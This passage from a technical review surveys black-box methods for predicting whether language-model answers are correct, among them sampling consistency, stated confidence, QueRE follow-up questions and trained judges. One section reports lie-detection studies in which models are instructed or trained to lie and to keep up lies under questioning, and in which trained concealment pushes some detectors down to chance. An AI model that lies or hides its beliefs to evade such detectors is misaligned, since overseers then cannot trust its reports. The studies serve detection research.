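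Requiring entailment in both directions can separate answers that a person would treat as the same. "The Danube, which also flows through Budapest" entails "The Danube", but "The Danube" doesn't entail the longer answer, so the two might be put in different groups. The entropy would then rise even though both answers name the same river.

Graph measures skip the grouping. They treat each answer as a node and connect every pair with a weight, the probability of entailment averaged over both directions. In Lin and colleagues' *degree* measure, the degree $D_i$ of answer *i* is the sum of its weights, including its weight with itself. With *M* answers, the uncertainty is

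$$U_{\text{Deg}} = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(M - D_i),$$

which is one minus the average weight. If the NLI model were completely sure of every judgment, the four Danube answers would have a degree of 4 and the Rhine answer a degree of 1, so the uncertainty would be (4 × 1 + 4)/25 = 0.32.

| Group sizes among five answers | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy | Degree measure |
|---|---|---|---|
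| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.72 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.80 |

Semantic entropy and the degree measure rank these seven patterns in the same order, so their AUROCs would be identical if every NLI judgment were a clear yes or no. In practice, the NLI model often gives intermediate probabilities. Semantic entropy converts each one to a yes or no, while the degree measure uses the probabilities directly, which also breaks ties.

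Both measures describe the question and not a particular answer. If the system had told its user "The Rhine", the semantic entropy would still be 0.50, the same as for a user who was told "The Danube". *SelfCheckGPT*, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, scores the answer itself. One version takes each sentence $o_j$ of the answer and averages the probability that the sampled answers $y_i$ contradict it:

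$$U(o_j) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(\text{contradiction} \mid y_i, o_j).$$

If we again assume clear NLI judgments, "The Danube" would score 0.2 against the five samples and "The Rhine" would score 0.8. Scoring each sentence separately also helps with long answers, where one sentence may be invented and the rest accurate.

When answers are numbers or option letters, a program can match them exactly without an NLI model. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested the entropy of five answers per prompt, grouped by exact match, on 130 prompts. The entropy's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o made few errors, so its 95% interval is wide, from 0.51 to 0.77.

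Arana and colleagues conclude that exact matching does as well as semantic entropy, but they also grouped answers by exact match when computing semantic entropy. They acknowledge that this makes the two methods functionally equivalent on such tasks, so the experiment can't show whether grouping by meaning helps.

Their AUROC was 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on school mathematics, but 0.96 on instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. The last result needs careful interpretation because the "answer" that the program extracted was whether the output obeyed the rule, so computing the score required already knowing whether the output was correct.

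### Errors that repeat

Comparing repeated answers measures how much they vary, so it can't detect an error that the model makes every time. A model that has learned a popular misconception may make such an error. If it answers "Sydney" all five times when asked for the capital of Australia, its semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if it answered "Canberra" all five times.

Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, put about 2,000 factual questions from two datasets to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is now obsolete. They then asked each question again, starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure but it could be" or "It must be". Depending on the phrase and dataset, 83% to 90% of the correct answers stayed the same, as did 33% to 48% of the incorrect ones. Phrases expressing certainty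 and doubt had similar effects.

The score has only two values, changed or unchanged, so the formula for two-valued scores gives an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75. This is a good result for one extra call. But even in the best case, a third of the wrong answers didn't change, and the check can't distinguish them from correct answers that also didn't change.

More samples would catch some of these errors, but not the ones that always recur. Suppose that the samples are unanimous for a share *u* of the incorrect answers and a share *v* of the correct ones. An agreement score gives all of these its highest value. Even if it ranked every other pair perfectly,

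$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - u\left(1 - \frac{v}{2}\right).$$

With *u* = 0.4 and *v* = 0.9, the limit is 0.78. A method can't exceed this limit by grouping answers or computing entropy better, because unanimous answers all form a single group.

Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, looked for the same problem in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used medical, science and general multiple-choice questions, but hid the options while the models reasoned. They divided the errors into those where at least one sample had reached the correct answer and those where none had. A user would want low scores for both, but every method based on votes or text similarity tended to score errors higher when no sample was correct. The AUROC for this comparison was between 0.06 and 0.44, where 0.5 would mean the two kinds of error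 scored alike.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. If one sample reached the correct answer and the final answer was still wrong, the samples can't have been unanimous, so their agreement will tend to be lower. In practice, though, agreement is still most misleading on questions where the model never finds the correct answer. Stated confidence didn't have this bias, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.62 for the same comparison, which is a good reason to combine the two signals.

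### Weighing an answer against its rivals

One way to combine them is *DiNCo* (Distractor-Normalized Coherence). Wang and Stengel-Eskin observe that models tend to accept claims about subjects they know little about. In their example, a model that knows nothing about a man called Kang Ji-hwan might state 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% confidence that he was born in 1990. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be right, and neither should be taken at face value.

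DiNCo has the model produce several rival answers, or *distractors*, and state its confidence in each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total. If *c(a)* is the stated confidence in answer *a*, and *r* runs over the rivals,

$$\text{NVC}(a) = \frac{c(a)}{\max\bigl(1,\; c(a) + \sum_r w_r\, c(r)\bigr)}.$$

NVC stands for normalized verbalized confidence. The weight $w_r$, which comes from an NLI model, is small if a rival duplicates other rivals or doesn't contradict the original answer. For Kang Ji-hwan, with full weight on the single rival, the total is 1.2 and the confidence in the answer 1980 falls from 0.6 to 0.5. More rivals with the same stated confidence would lower it further. Taking the maximum with 1 keeps the division from raising a confidence when the model gives every candidate a low one.

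DiNCo's final score is the average of NVC and self-consistency. If three of five sampled answers gave 1980, the score would be (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use five sampled answers and five distractors, ten in total, and compare DiNCo with methods limited to the same total.

In a test of the idea behind DiNCo, Qwen3-8B rated its confidence in ten candidate answers for each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Its total confidence was higher on average for questions it had answered incorrectly. On four small open models, DiNCo reached AUROCs of 0.817 to 0.879 on TriviaQA, 0.03 to 0.06 above the best competing method for each model. On Qwen3-8B, self-consistency still had a lower AUROC than DiNCo when it used 100 samples instead of ten.

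But these results depended on token probabilities, because DiNCo used P(True) for confidence and the model's most likely outputs as distractors. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a text-only version on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Its AUROC was 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.697 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while self-consistency scored 0.750 and 0.748. The text-only version had lower calibration error than self-consistency on both models, but a user without token probabilities would have ranked answers better by counting matching ones. With token probabilities, DiNCo's AUROC rose to 0.786 and 0.762.

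### A comparison of 24 methods

Papers that propose a method usually test it on their own choice of models and questions, which makes their figures hard to compare. In June 2026, Wang and Zhang published results for 24 methods tested under the same conditions. The target models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, and the questions came from four datasets. TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and CoQA (questions in a conversation about a text) were open-ended, and TruthfulQA was multiple-choice.

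They tested each model on 500 questions per dataset and set aside another 50 for tuning. For methods that needed repeated answers, they sampled five at a temperature of 1.0.

The table gives average AUROCs for the four kinds of stated confidence. The open-ended figures are averages over 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the multiple-choice figures are averages over the four models. With five samples, the score is the average confidence within a group of answers that have the same meaning, and the final answer comes from the group with the highest average.

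| Request | Open-ended, one pass | Open-ended, five samples | Multiple-choice, one pass | Multiple-choice, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then rate | 0.721 | 0.808 | 0.758 | 0.809 |
| TopK, two candidates | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.800 | 0.848 |
| VPD | 0.771 | 0.825 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Hedging words | 0.698 | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.781 |

The 11 methods that only compare repeated answers averaged between 0.756 and 0.783 on the open-ended questions. Semantic entropy scored 0.761, the degree measure 0.782 and SelfCheckGPT 0.783. Methods that used graded NLI judgments did slightly better than those that measured how similar the answers were as numerical vectors. Wang and Zhang suggest that two answers can have similar vectors and still give different dates or names.

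With the same number of samples, asking the model for its confidence worked better than comparing its answers. Even hedging words, the weakest of the four requests, had a higher average over five samples than any method that only compared answers. VPD scored 0.771 in a single pass, close to the comparison methods, which took about six times as many calls because they used five samples as well as the answer itself. For anyone who plans to sample five answers, asking for a confidence with each one is therefore probably worthwhile.

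The comparison methods all judged the same low-temperature answers, but averaging stated confidence sometimes selected a different answer, so the AUROCs come from slightly different sets of correct and incorrect answers. This probably explains little of the difference in AUROC, because average accuracy was about 70% either way.

*SteerConf*, which combines several signals, had the highest open-ended average of all the methods, 0.826. It repeats the question with prompts that push the model toward caution or toward confidence. It scores an answer highly only if the average confidence is high, the confidence stays steady across prompts, and the answers agree. *BSDetector* also combines signals, by averaging the agreement between answers and the model's verdict on its own answer, but its open-ended average was 0.776.

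DiNCo reached 0.817, much better than its text-only results on SimpleQA. The two tests are hard to compare because Wang and Zhang used different questions and simplified the method. They appear to have got the candidates and their confidences from a single prompt similar to TopK. Wang and Stengel-Eskin advise against this because a model given all the candidates together can make its confidences add up by simple arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency that DiNCo is meant to detect.

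More elaborate methods didn't reliably do better. *Collab*, in which ten agents answer and deliberate, scored 0.787, which is lower than the score from asking for a TopK confidence five times. A method that compares the steps in different chains of reasoning scored 0.698, perhaps because sound arguments for the same answer can take different steps.

On the multiple-choice questions, the two best methods were both designed for a known set of options. *T3*, which scored 0.858, has the model write an argument for every option and then assign probabilities after reading all the arguments. *UF*, which scored 0.856, combines the spread of sampled answers with a test of how consistently the model keeps its choice. The test replaces the chosen option with "all other options are wrong" and checks whether the model picks that replacement. TopK over five samples scored 0.848. SteerConf, the best method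 on open-ended questions, fell to 0.765, and semantic entropy fell to 0.692.

It isn't clear how much of this change is due to the multiple-choice format. TruthfulQA was the only multiple-choice dataset, and its questions target common misconceptions, which are errors a model is likely to repeat. Semantic entropy might do better on other multiple-choice questions.

Differences between individual methods may also be unreliable. GPT-5-mini answered about 28 of the 500 CoQA questions wrongly with the VPD prompt. With so few errors, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.05 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. On this combination of model and dataset, VPD's AUROC fell from 0.803 to 0.727 when the number of samples rose from one to five. This drop goes against the general trend and could easily be due to chance. Averages over the 12 combinations are steadier, but the gap of 0.001 between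 SteerConf and VPD is meaningless, and VPD was better calibrated.

The best method also changed with the target model. On the open-ended questions, SteerConf had the highest AUROC for the two Qwen models, VPD over five samples did for DeepSeek, and TopK over five samples did for GPT-5-mini. There is good evidence that stated confidence improves when averaged over samples, but it is not settled whether SteerConf, VPD, TopK or DiNCo is best, so users would have to test them on their own model.

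### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* allowed up to 60,000 tokens for each sample. It tested stated confidence, self-consistency and the average of the two on gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B across 17 tasks. With more than one sample, each score is for the most common answer, and the stated confidence is averaged over the samples that gave that answer.

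| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining self-consistency and stated confidence with two samples beat using either signal alone with eight, in all three areas. The paper attributes this to the signals carrying different information, and finds that they are least correlated when there are few samples. Ties probably contribute too, because self-consistency can only be 0.5 or 1 with two samples. This leaves a large share of pairs tied, and stated confidence can break those ties. That would also help explain why the weight given to each signal hardly mattered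 as long as neither weight was zero.

For a reasoning model, drawing a second sample and averaging stated confidence with self-consistency looks like the best use of limited compute. Going from two samples to eight requires four times as many samples and adds only about 0.02 to AUROC outside mathematics. These figures are averages, and individual subjects differ. On law questions, more samples barely improved stated confidence, from 0.574 to 0.594, while self-consistency reached 0.668. Combining signals also does not always help. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports that a combined score raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973 but gave Sonnet 0.926, lower than either its stated confidence or its P(True) alone.

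The wording of the request mattered less than taking a second sample. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* compared three ways of asking for confidence along with the answer and three ways of rating the whole chain of thought in a separate pass. Simply asking for a number was the best or second-best method in mathematics and the other STEM subjects, but among the weaker ones in the humanities. Rating the hedging language in the chain of thought was the worst method in all three areas, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.72. This agrees with the poor results for hedging words in answers.

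A chain of thought can also help predict whether an answer is correct, without any further questions to the model. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues cut each chain into overlapping 30-word passages and convert the passages and the possible answers into vectors. Their score is high if the next-to-last passage is much closer to one answer than to the others. They skip the last passage because it often just restates the model's choice. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, closeness between the last passage and an answer was even a sign that the answer was wrong.

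They combined this score with stated confidence and a measure of *coverage*, which is whether a second model's list of candidates includes the correct answer. With four chains of thought, the combination had a median AUROC of 0.78 over six pairs of model and dataset, compared with 0.71 for self-consistency over eight. This comparison favors the combination because its weights come from a regression fitted to labelled answers, and because the coverage measure appears to rely on a judge that checks candidates against the reference answer, which a deployed system wouldn't have. A narrower test scored the answers self-consistency had chosen, using only the distance between passages and answers. The median gain was 0.060 over 18 settings, but that score was also fitted to labelled data, which counting votes doesn't need.

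## Training a classifier on the model's answers to follow-up questions

Anyone who has graded some of a target model's past answers can use them to train a correctness predictor. QueRE (Question Representation Elicitation) asks the model roughly 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer and learns which replies tend to follow correct answers. Sam and colleagues first described it in a preprint, *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box LLMs through Self-Queries* (2025), and presented it at the NeurIPS conference later that year. A lie detector from 2023 worked in much the same way.

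### How QueRE scores an answer

QueRE has four steps:

1. The target model answers the question *x*, picking the likeliest token at every position. The result is its *greedy* answer, *a*.
2. A program adds a follow-up question $q_j$ after the question and answer, and records the probability that the model replies "yes", calculated in the same way as P(True). It then goes back to the original answer and adds the next follow-up question instead, so no reply can influence another.
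3. The program adds a few other features. One is the probability of "yes" to "Will you answer this question correctly?", asked before the answer. Another is the probability of "yes" to "Do you think your answer is correct?", asked after it. If the question has a fixed set of options, the program adds the probability of each one. For open-ended questions it adds the log-probability of the whole answer, and for OpenAI's models the five highest token probabilities that the interface returns.
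4. A logistic regression, fitted to answers that have known grades, combines the features into a score.

If $z_j$ is the value of feature *j* and $\beta_j$ is its weight, the score is

$$s(x, a) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-\beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_j\bigr)}.$$

As an invented example, suppose there are only three follow-up questions and the regression gives them the weights 2, −3 and −1, with $\beta_0$ = 0.5. If the model's probability of answering "yes" is 0.9 for "Are you certain?", 0.3 for "Would you change your answer?" and 0.2 for "Can you create images?", the sum is 0.5 + 1.8 − 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.2 and the score is 0.77.

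All three questions are on the real list. Sam and colleagues wrote nine questions themselves, mostly variations on "Are you sure about that?", and had GPT-4 write 40 more. A few of GPT-4's questions are about the answer, such as "Do you think your answer could be misunderstood?" Most are about the model in general, such as "Are you capable of generating poetry?" and "Do you use encryption to secure data?" The true answers to these general questions don't depend on what the model has just said. They can help the classifier only if the probability of "yes" shifts with the preceding text, and shifts differently after correct and incorrect answers.

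Fitting the regression sets the size and sign of each question's weight, so nobody has to know in advance whether a "yes" suggests a correct answer. More flexible classifiers don't seem necessary. When Sam and colleagues replaced the regression with a small neural network, the AUROC on open-ended questions changed by less than 0.02.

### Results on LLaMA3 and GPT models

The target models were LLaMA3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. For the two smaller LLaMA3 models, Sam and colleagues trained the classifier on the first 5,000 questions of each dataset's training set, or on all of them if there were fewer. For the other three models, they used 1,000 questions to save computation. They tested on the first 1,000 questions of each test set.

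Natural Questions (factual questions) and SQuAD (reading comprehension) are open-ended. The other five datasets have fixed answer options. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and WinoGrande has questions about which of two things a sentence refers to. In HaluEval the target model judges whether a chatbot's reply contains a hallucination, and in DHate it judges whether a comment is hateful. The table gives QueRE's AUROC from the preprint.

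| Dataset | LLaMA3-3B | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SQuAD | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| WinoGrande | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| DHate | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

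By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUROC of 0.67 measured on 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers has a standard error of 0.017. The error would be larger if the same 1,000 answers were split unequally. Most of the WinoGrande results are therefore hard to distinguish from guessing.

On the open-ended questions, QueRE is excellent for the LLaMA3 models but mediocre for OpenAI's. The conference version gives almost the same figure for the OpenAI models on Natural Questions, 0.68. Semantic entropy or self-consistency did better on both models, and neither method needs graded answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, QueRE's AUROCs for the two OpenAI models were 0.77 and 0.73.

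Much of the gap between the two model families exists without the follow-up questions. On Natural Questions, responses to the single question "Do you think your answer is correct?" predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.85 for the LLaMA3 models, compared with 0.60 and 0.61 for the OpenAI models. The log-probability of the answer had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.91 for the LLaMA3 models but was near chance for the OpenAI models (0.51 and 0.50). QueRE's AUROCs were higher than those of the single question by 0.10 to 0.16 for the LLaMA3 models and by 0.06 to 0.07 for the OpenAI models.

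The LLaMA3 figures also seem to depend on the experimental setup. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.546 for Llama-3-8B's P(True) on Natural Questions, while essentially the same question, used alone, gave 0.850 in the QueRE preprint. The model and dataset were nominally the same, yet this difference of 0.3 is larger than anything QueRE gains from its other questions. The prompts and grading methods differed. *Semantic Token Clustering* had a language model judge the answers, while Sam and colleagues checked them against a list of valid ones.

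List matching could make LLaMA3's errors unusually easy to spot. If it marked some answers wrong because they were rambling or in the wrong format, a predictor could identify them without using any factual information. Sam and colleagues put two worked examples before each Natural Questions prompt to improve the format of the answers, so format was evidently a concern. This explanation is only a guess, but it would also explain why the smallest LLaMA3 model has the highest AUROC on both open-ended datasets.

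The preprint also compares QueRE with four ways of asking for a stated confidence, including TopK. On HaluEval, these methods scored between 0.47 and 0.57 for the two smaller LLaMA3 models, while QueRE scored 0.75 and 0.68. This is a weak test because it covers one dataset and small models tend to give the same confidence for everything.

Because the predictor has few features, Sam and colleagues can prove a lower bound on how often it classifies new answers correctly. The bound, which holds with 99% confidence, is 81% for LLaMA3-8B on SQuAD but only 52% for LLaMA3-70B on BoolQ. They balanced the classes for this calculation, so guessing would give 50%. The bound applies only to new questions from the same source as the training questions.

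These target models are all old now. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and GPT-4o-mini and the LLaMA3 models from 2024. By September 2026, Hayes and colleagues were training their predictor on answers from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and had to look for difficult benchmarks to find enough errors. It is unknown whether QueRE would rank the answers of such models as well as it ranks LLaMA3's. The GPT results are not encouraging, and they are probably a better guide to newer models than the LLaMA3 results.

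### When the interface returns only text

QueRE needs log-probabilities for its features. A user with text-only access would have to estimate them by asking each follow-up question *k* times and counting the "yes" replies.

Probabilities close to 1 are particularly hard to tell apart by sampling. If *k* is ten, a model that says "yes" with probability 0.99 will say it all ten times in about 90% of cases, and a model with a probability of 0.90 will do so in about 35%. The regression can't use the difference if both come out as ten out of ten. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies models that check reasoning, makes a similar point about a single sampled verdict. It describes the verdict as a one-bit degradation of the underlying probability, which creates many ties and loses most of the ranking information. Fifty replies together would produce far fewer ties, though each would still be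 a coarse measurement.

Sam and colleagues analyze this problem in their Proposition 1. Let *n* be the number of graded answers and *k* the number of samples per follow-up question. As both grow, the weights fitted to sampled frequencies approach the best weights for the true probabilities, and the error shrinks at the rate

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\sqrt{n}}{k}\right).$$

The first term is the usual error from having a limited number of graded answers. The second comes from sampling, and it disappears if *k* grows faster than the square root of *n*.

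This result is reassuring in principle, but a user can't work out from it how many samples to take, because the constants are unknown. If we ignore them, the second term is as small as the first only when *k* equals *n*. With 1,000 graded answers and 50 questions, that would require 50 million replies. For a fixed *k*, the bound gets worse as graded answers are added, which suggests that it is loose. The proposition also covers only the weights. A new answer's features are sampled frequencies too, and their noise can change the ranking even if the weights are perfect.

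The experiment is more encouraging. Sam and colleagues replaced the true probabilities with averages of *k* samples for GPT-3.5 on HaluEval and DHate, and AUROC fell by less than 0.02. They conclude that QueRE can be used without log-probabilities, but the test supports this less firmly than it seems to:

- On HaluEval, QueRE's AUROC with the true probabilities was only 0.589. It had just 0.089 to lose before reaching chance, so a drop of 0.02 would be more than a fifth of the signal. DHate, at 0.744, is the more informative of the two.
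- Both datasets have fixed options. QueRE did best on open-ended questions, where it also uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and a user can't easily estimate that by sampling because a long answer may never recur word for word.
- The samples were simulated. A program drew "yes" or "no" from the log-probabilities that GPT-3.5's interface had returned, which avoids the problem of a real model replying "As an AI, I don't have personal beliefs" instead of either.

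The other obstacle is the number of calls. With log-probabilities, QueRE takes about 50 calls per answer, each producing a single token. If it used ten samples per question instead, it would take about 500 calls per answer, or 500,000 to collect features for 1,000 training answers. Some interfaces return several replies per request, which reduces the number of requests but not replies. Reasoning models would add a chain of thought to every reply unless the user can switch the reasoning off. Self-consistency over five samples takes five calls, and it is far from clear that QueRE ranks answers any better on the OpenAI models.

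### What the replies might encode

Sam and colleagues ran ablations that varied the questions in QueRE. The results cast doubt on reading QueRE as evidence that models can detect their own errors and will report them if asked enough questions.

On BoolQ, DHate and HaluEval, AUROC rose with the number of follow-up questions, but each added question helped less. This test used random subsets of the questions and left out the confidence and answer-probability features. Someone with a limited budget could therefore ask fewer questions and keep much of the benefit. Making the questions more varied by human standards didn't reliably help. Questions that GPT-4 wrote to be "diverse, distinct, and varied" were not consistently better than a set it wrote to be repetitive.

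They then replaced the questions with statements unrelated to the answer, such as "Rain pattered gently on the window, a soothing symphony for those nestled warmly inside." The program still recorded the probability of "yes" as the next token. These statements carried information about correctness, but they usually gave a lower AUROC than the questions for the same number of calls. With enough statements, the AUROC sometimes matched or exceeded that of the questions.

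The probability of "yes" probably depends on everything in the model's context, including the question and the answer, and each follow-up text measures that dependence in a slightly different way. The regression would then find a combination of these probabilities that correlates with correctness. The model can't be reporting doubts about its answer when it responds to a sentence about rain. This explanation is an inference from the ablations. Sam and colleagues don't test it directly, but they caution that they treat the features as uninterpretable inputs to a classifier.

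Other experiments in the paper fit this explanation. Classifiers trained on the same kind of features could often identify almost perfectly which size of LLaMA3 had produced them. They could also detect whether the model had a hidden instruction to answer incorrectly, with 87% accuracy for GPT-3.5 and 95% for GPT-4o-mini on BoolQ. So the features contain a good deal of information about the model and its instructions as well as about the answer.

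If that is right, QueRE may be learning partly about the questions rather than the answers. Suppose a model often gets questions about sports results wrong, and its probability of answering "yes" to "Do you have access to real-time data?" is slightly higher after those questions than after others. The regression could then give sports answers low scores without detecting an error in any particular answer. Those scores would help predict correctness on a dataset with the same mix of topics, but they wouldn't help distinguish a correct sports answer from an incorrect one.

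One could check this by asking a different model the same follow-up questions, after showing it the original question and the target model's answer. If its replies predicted correctness equally well, the signal would come from the text rather than from the target model's knowledge of itself.

### Transfer to other datasets and models

A predictor that has learned about topics and formats should do worse on a new dataset than one that has found a general sign of error. Sam and colleagues trained QueRE on one open-ended dataset and tested it on the other, using LLaMA3-70B. They also trained it on one size of LLaMA3 and tested it on another, using SQuAD. The last column of the table gives the AUROC from using only the question "Do you think your answer is correct?"

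| Tested on | Trained on | AUROC after transfer | AUROC without transfer | Single question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 70B | SQuAD, 70B | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.798 |
| SQuAD, 70B | Natural Questions, 70B | 0.793 | 0.894 | 0.782 |
| SQuAD, 8B | SQuAD, another size | 0.841 | 0.949 | 0.793 |
| SQuAD, 70B | SQuAD, another size | 0.830 | 0.894 | 0.782 |

QueRE had the highest AUROC of the methods tested in all four cases, and Sam and colleagues call it the best approach when there are no graded answers from the new task. But the single question takes only one call and no training, and QueRE's advantage over it was often small. On SQuAD with LLaMA3-70B, the advantage was 0.11 when the training data came from SQuAD and 0.01 when they came from Natural Questions. Moving to another model size cut it to about 0.05. QueRE kept most of its advantage only when moving from SQuAD to Natural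 Questions, and there the log-probability of the answer, another single feature, scored 0.833.

These transfers are also easy, because both datasets consist of short factual questions and the models belong to one family. It is not known how well a classifier trained on trivia would do on mathematics or medical advice, or how well one trained on LLaMA3 would do on GPT. Until someone tests this, users should expect to need graded answers from their own task and model, and to collect new ones when the provider updates the model.

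### The same method as a lie detector

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, used follow-up questions to detect lies rather than mistakes. They counted an answer as a lie only if it was wrong and the model gave the right answer when prompted normally. To get examples, they told GPT-3.5 to answer factual questions either honestly or with a lie.

One method asks the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after each answer: 24 about lying, 10 factual and 14 ambiguous. Like QueRE, it asks each question separately, directly after the original answer. It records only whether "yes" or "no" was more likely and fits a logistic regression to the 48 replies. Because it needs only one reply per question, it works with text-only access and uses about a tenth as many replies as QueRE with ten samples per question.

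Asking the model directly whether it had lied would not have worked well, because GPT-3.5's answers stayed consistent with its lies in more than 80% of cases when it was questioned about them. Questions unrelated to the lie worked better than one might expect, even nonsense such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" Without retraining, the detector also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, and on lies that models produced while playing a salesperson. Pacchiardi and colleagues did not expect it to generalize so widely and say they don't fully understand why it did.

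Lies may be easier to detect this way than honest mistakes. After a model follows an instruction to lie, that instruction remains in its context during the follow-up questions and can affect its replies. The fine-tuned models had a similar cue, a label marking whether the honest or the lying persona was in use. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia by mistake has no such cue in its context.

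Later tests suggest that the cue matters. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) evaluated four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. One was a classifier in the style of Pacchiardi and colleagues that used the log-probabilities of the replies. Two were probes that read the model's activations, and the fourth was a language model that read the chain of thought. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest statements. Guessing gives 0.5.

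Their first test used 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that were told to lie about trivia. Half of the prompts that told a model to lie also told it to keep up the lie if challenged, which should make follow-up questions less useful. All four detectors still tended to do better on more capable models.

For the second test, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as their assumption that the user was a woman. They kept only cases in which the chain of thought showed that the model believed the opposite of what it told the user. On prompted lies from the same models without this training, the log-probability classifier and the probes had reached median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained models, the classifier and the older probe fell to about 0.5, which is chance. The newer probe scored 0.65, and the chain-of-thought reader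 scored 0.82, partly because the selection of cases favored it.

This shows that a classifier on follow-up replies can work across dozens of models and still depend on how the examples were produced. It doesn't show that QueRE fails, since QueRE learns from the target model's own graded mistakes, not from staged lies. But training QueRE on deliberately provoked errors, because real ones are scarce, would carry the same risk.

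### Cheaper features for the same classifier

No independent group appears to have published a replication of QueRE. *Pinocchio* (Hayes and colleagues, 2026) and *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) both train correctness predictors for black-box models, but neither seems to compare its predictor with QueRE. Like QueRE, the second paper fits a simple classifier to graded answers, but its features take much less compute to obtain.

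Some predictors start with one or more existing scores, such as a stated confidence or semantic entropy, and add features based on similar past questions. They set aside some of the graded answers as a reference set and look up the questions in it that are most similar to the new one. The added features are how similar those questions are and whether the target model answered them correctly. If it answered seven of the ten most similar questions correctly, that is some evidence about whether the new answer is correct. The lookup requires no further calls to the target model.

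Mbacke and colleagues report that their classifiers consistently improved on the scores they started from, across datasets and models, though the best type of classifier varied with the task. They argue that needing graded answers is a small drawback, because nobody should deploy an untrained score without first testing it on graded answers anyway. The same argument applies to QueRE, but it is unclear how much of QueRE's advantage over untrained methods comes from the follow-up questions and how much from the training. QueRE did beat some trained alternatives that used other features. Isolating the contribution of the questions, however, would require fitting the same regression to the model's stated confidence, the agreement among a few samples and the model's record on similar questions, then checking whether adding the replies to 50 follow-up questions improves it. For a user with text-only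 access, the smaller classifier without those replies is the more sensible one to try first.

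## Separate models trained to judge the answers

QueRE needs dozens of further replies from the target model for every answer it scores. Someone who has kept and graded the model's past answers can instead train a predictor that scores new answers without calling the target model again. These predictors range from a logistic regression with a few dozen inputs to a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters.

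### Altered prompts

Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, went only part of the way. They train on graded answers but still sample the target model, using altered versions of the prompt. A model that knows the answer should give it again after a harmless change, so they make four such changes:

- translating the text into French and back, which paraphrases it
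- moving sentences that contain names to random places
- repeating one of those sentences two more times
- deleting common words such as "the" and "are"

They collect five responses to the original prompt and five to each altered one. For each set of five, they count the groups of responses with the same meaning and measure how much wording the responses share. For longer responses, an eleventh feature measures whether one part contradicts another. A logistic regression fitted to 1,000 graded answers combines the features.

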